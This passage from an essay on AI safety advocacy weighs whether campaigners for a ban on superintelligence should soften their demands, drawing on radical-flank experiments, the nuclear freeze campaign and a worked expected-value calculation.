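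The minimum wage is an easy case, however, because everyone knows that campaigners for $15 might like more. If an AI safety advocate asks only for incident reports, an expert may realise that he wants more, but a backbench MP who has never heard of superintelligence will probably assume he thinks incident reports are enough.

Other readers said that Leahy and Alfour had misjudged what people believed. Paul Christiano, whom they had singled out for his silence, answered that he had never hidden his views. He often said that the risk would be lower if the world built AI later and more slowly, and usually added that this would be costly and politically difficult. A few days earlier, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), he had written that the safest action "in an ideal world" would be to pause immediately. But he wanted a pause to be global, lasting and enforced,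 and to cover the production of computing hardware. He thought that if Western companies alone stopped large training runs, development might move to countries with laxer rules, and the companies might catch up quickly afterwards with more hardware.

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said he would press a magic button that stopped progress towards AGI for 50 years. But he doubted that a general pause by governments would be good policy, and he didn't want to push researchers into calling for one. He thought climate scientists had helped their cause by saying that warming was real, but that pressure on them to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt it.

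The accusation fits someone who privately thinks a ban is necessary but lets officials believe that a modest measure will do. It doesn't fit Christiano or Hubinger, because they stated both what they would prefer in principle and what they would support in practice.

People who refuse to soften their demands can also mislead. In October 2023 ControlAI sent a truck around Parliament Square in London. It played a video of Christiano giving his estimate of the chance of an AI takeover, and its back read "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control", although Christiano was one of the main supporters of responsible scaling. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's essay thought the quotations were accurate but worried that passers-by would assume the people shown agreed with the rest of the campaign.

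### Can anyone steer the Overton window?

An advocate who holds back her full demand is predicting that a modest request now will make the larger one respectable later. In 2026 David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, argued that hardly anyone can predict this. She would need to know which listeners matter, who will repeat her words, how opponents will twist them, and how everyone else will respond to the twisted version. Past successes make such predictions look easier than they are, because people forget the many slogans that never caught on.

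One of Manheim's examples is "Defund the Police". Some activists hoped in 2020 that an extreme slogan would make moderate police reforms look reasonable. Instead, Republicans attached it to Democrats who had never supported it, and the association hurt the moderate reforms too. His other example is effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work. Many of its members spoke of "global catastrophes" when they meant extinction. When better AI made the public interested almost overnight, the movement's cautious statements had left it poorly prepared to make its case. Manheim concedes that this account also relies on hindsight, and that the credibility the movement built up probably helped.

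Manheim accepts that people can sometimes plan a sequence of arguments if they have a well-defined audience, institutional support and quick feedback. Lawyers who bring a series of test cases are in this position. A lobbyist who drafts an amendment with a committee's staff arguably is too, but a campaigner trying to change what a whole country finds respectable is not. Manheim's argument also counts against demanding a ban merely to make audits look moderate, but not against demanding a ban because one wants it.

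Trevor Levin, who also works on AI policy, worries more about radical demands. He thinks the metaphor of the Overton window hides the risk that such demands will backfire, since trying to open a real window doesn't usually close it. Busy officials who hear a radical demand may decide that the whole movement behind it is unreasonable. In his view, the most effective groups in Washington look for small wins that are useful in themselves and leave less to ask for next time. His example was the reporting rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which had officials collect information about the most powerful models. Levin expected that expanding this role would be easier than creating it from nothing. But Trump easily reversed this small win by revoking the order.

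Others who know Washington disagreed with Levin. One replied that Congress now passes few bills, and those tend to be large. Another had asked 20 to 40 policymakers what annoyed them about meetings. They complained about visitors who were badly informed or wasted their time, but none mentioned radical ideas.

### Do radicals make moderates look reasonable?

Levin wanted systematic evidence. The closest available is research on the radical flank effect, the helpful or harmful effect that a movement's radical groups have on support for its moderate ones. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group and then about a second, moderate group, whose description was always the same. The researchers varied the first group's agenda (moderate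 or radical) and its tactics (peaceful or radical).

In the first experiment, on animal rights, the radical agenda was to end all human use of animals, and the radical tactics included throwing blood and entrails over meat delivery trucks. In the second, on climate, the radical agenda was to stop using all fossil fuels within a year, and the radical activists damaged company property and threw stones at employees' cars.

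Radical tactics by the first group raised support for the moderates from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate experiment. Both increases are small, about 0.14 of a standard deviation. The moderates seemed less extreme by comparison, and participants identified with them more. A radical agenda had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment, but it reduced support for the group that held it. In the animal rights experiment, support for that group was 2.53 with the radical agenda and 4.46 with the moderate one.

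Groups that want to ban superintelligence are radical mostly in their agenda, not their tactics, which include holding marches and briefing politicians. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that the demand for a ban will make a law on audits look moderate.

Even the effect of tactics is uncertain. Simpson and colleagues point out that participants read about the two groups in quick succession, which probably made the contrast stronger. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, an experiment with 8,001 people in France, found no benefit for a moderate group. Extreme protests, such as blocking public transport or damaging infrastructure, also reduced support for climate policies. In 2024, Dasch and colleagues reported a sizeable benefit for moderates, with a difference of 0.50 of a standard deviation in their first study. Kane (2025) repeated that study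 in *Replication of The Radical Flank* and found a difference of 0.03, although with only 127 participants.

An Austrian experiment with 1,407 people suggests one reason for the mixed results. *They're going too far* reports that radicals helped a moderate group only when the moderates distanced themselves from the radicals' actions rather than endorsing them. If this also applied to demands, a group that wanted audits would gain by publicly distancing itself from a group that wanted a ban, which is close to what Leahy and Alfour complained about. But the experiment was about radical actions, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on AI policy.

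### What the nuclear freeze won

Experiments that last a few minutes can't show what happens to a large demand after a government grants part of it. The American campaign for a nuclear freeze is a useful case because it changed its demand at the start and the government later took up a different demand.

The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* reports that in 1979 some peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Randall Forsberg, an arms researcher, told them that most Americans would agree if the groups asked the Soviet Union to stop too. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" became the basis of a mass movement for both countries to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012) reports that a million people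 marched in New York on 12 June 1982.

The Reagan administration had already borrowed an idea from protesters in Europe. In November 1981 Reagan announced the "zero option", an offer to cancel new American missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own medium-range missiles. According to History News Network, Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor that evening that officials had taken the idea from her movement's banners. The site describes the offer as a way to undermine the administration's critics. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a nonbinding resolution for a nuclear freeze. Later that month it voted to fund a new nuclear missile, the MX.

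Reagan later embraced nuclear disarmament himself. A retrospective from the Foreign Policy Association says this "neatly took the wind out of the sails of the peace movement", and that people lost sight of the demand to stop producing weapons. It speculates that a global freeze might have kept India and Pakistan from becoming nuclear powers.

But the government also cut its weapons. In 1987 the zero option became the basis of a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles, and in 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union began cutting their short-range nuclear weapons by roughly 90 per cent. A freeze would have left all of these in place. People who had marched for fewer weapons therefore got more than the campaign had asked for, but without the binding end to production that others wanted.

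Historians disagree about how much credit the campaign deserves. *Freeze!*, the Arms Control Association's review of a book by Henry Richard Maar, agrees with him that the movement significantly influenced Reagan's policies. In *Institutionalizing Dissent* (1993), the political scientist David Meyer studied how American institutions coped with the movement. In 2024 he credited anti-nuclear campaigns more generally with helping to restrain testing, spending and some weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power and the end of the cold war must explain much of the disarmament, so we can't tell from this case whether campaigners would have won a freeze by refusing to accept anything else.

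### A worked example

A simple calculation shows what an advocate has to believe before she accepts official terms. The numbers are invented. Suppose the policy she really wants is worth 100, and she has a 20 per cent chance of getting it later. If she asks for it directly, she has a 3 per cent chance of getting it now, and a refusal leaves the later chance intact. The expected value of asking directly is:

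3 + 0.97 × 20 = 22.4

If she uses official terms instead, she has a 50 per cent chance of a smaller win worth 10, which adds 5. She also keeps some chance, *p*, of getting the full policy later. The expected value is:

5 + 100*p*

Official terms are the better choice only if *p*, the later chance, stays above 17.4 per cent. That allows a drop of less than 2.6 percentage points from the original 20 per cent, or about an eighth. If officials announce that they have dealt with the problem and *p* falls to 10 per cent, official terms are worth only 15. If the small win leads to bigger ones, as Levin hopes, and *p* rises to 30 per cent, they are worth 35.

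The calculation assumes that a refusal does no damage, that the smaller win keeps its value even if the full policy follows, that a success is worth the same whenever it comes, and that she has to choose one approach. It also gives no weight to honesty. The table shows what happens when some of these assumptions change.

| Change to the example | Value of asking directly | When official terms are better |
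|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | Later chance stays above 17.4% |
| A refusal cuts the later chance to 15% | 17.6 | Later chance stays above 12.6% |
| The smaller win is worth 20 | 22.4 | Later chance stays above 12.4% |
| The smaller win adds nothing if the full policy follows | 22.4 | Later chance stays above 18.3% |
| The later chance is only 5% to begin with | 7.9 | Later chance stays above 2.9% |
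| There is no later chance | 3 | Always: they are worth 5 |
| There is no later chance and the smaller win is worth 4 | 3 | Never: they are worth 2 |

The last three rows show the effect of short timelines. If dangerous AI may arrive within two or three years, an advocate has less of a later chance to protect, which favours taking a small win now. But many small wins are valuable mainly because governments can build on them. A reporting rule that might have grown into a licensing system after ten years is worth much less if there are only two years left. With no later chance, the smaller win has to be worth more than 6 to justify official terms. Levin accepted that if there is no time to build on small wins, a 2 per cent chance of a policy that would work is the better bet.

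An advocate who expects dangerous AI soon should judge a modest measure by what it would do on its own. The power to shut down a runaway system could be worth having immediately, but a promise to study the problem probably wouldn't be.

If Manheim is right, nobody can predict whether a choice of words will change the odds of a treaty by 2.6 points. The calculation still shows that the decision depends heavily on the chance of a treaty later. Christiano reasoned similarly about responsible scaling policies. He supported them because he expected them to make regulation more likely, and said he would have "significant reservations" if he thought they made it harder.

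### Protecting the larger demand

Advocates can take several precautions to protect that later chance, or at least to notice when it is shrinking. Researchers have tested only one of them in experiments, dividing roles between groups.

**Advocates can state their full aim publicly.** Holden Karnofsky did this in *We're not ready* (2023), after people told him that, while promoting scaling policies, he should say openly whether he favoured a pause. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) called the policies a first step and warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough. An advocate might tell an official, "We support this reporting rule. We also want a ban on superintelligence, and this rule isn't one." That answers the charge of dishonesty, though it may put off an official who dislikes the larger aim. The evidence that such openness protects the larger demand comes only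 from individual cases. For example, some American groups kept asking for abolition of the death penalty while they talked about innocence, and ControlAI has won support for modest measures while openly seeking a ban.

**A group can define the term it borrows.** One that adopts "AI security" could say in writing that the term includes models that escape control without any human attacker. Christiano had doubts about the term "responsible scaling" because he thought people could reasonably complain that a company causing a 1 per cent risk of extinction wasn't responsible, but he cared more about what the policies contained than what they were called. There is no direct evidence that a definition stops a term's meaning from drifting, and officials and companies can ignore it. Anthropic's original responsible scaling policy was fairly specific about when the company would pause, and the company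 later weakened that promise. Because the policy was in writing, outsiders could see what had changed.

Before a group adopts a term, it can **set a review date** and write down what would make it drop the term. It might do so if no official or company has a new duty after a year, if officials cite the small win as a reason to do nothing more, or if its own staff have stopped mentioning the full aim. Christiano named a condition that would change his mind but no date for checking it. This precaution is common sense rather than a research finding. A group that expects dangerous AI soon should review its choice after months rather than years.

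**Groups can divide the roles.** One can ask for the ban while another works on the smaller measure. In the worked example, if neither affected the other's chances, the two efforts together would be worth 3 + 0.97 × 25, or about 27.3, which is more than either alone. But groups in the same movement do affect each other, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether radicals help moderates. The Austrian results suggest that moderates benefit from keeping their distance from radicals, but if they do so by calling a ban extreme, they may reduce the chance of ever getting one. A group could instead say that it works on audits and leaves the case for a ban to others, though nobody has tested whether that would bring the same benefit.
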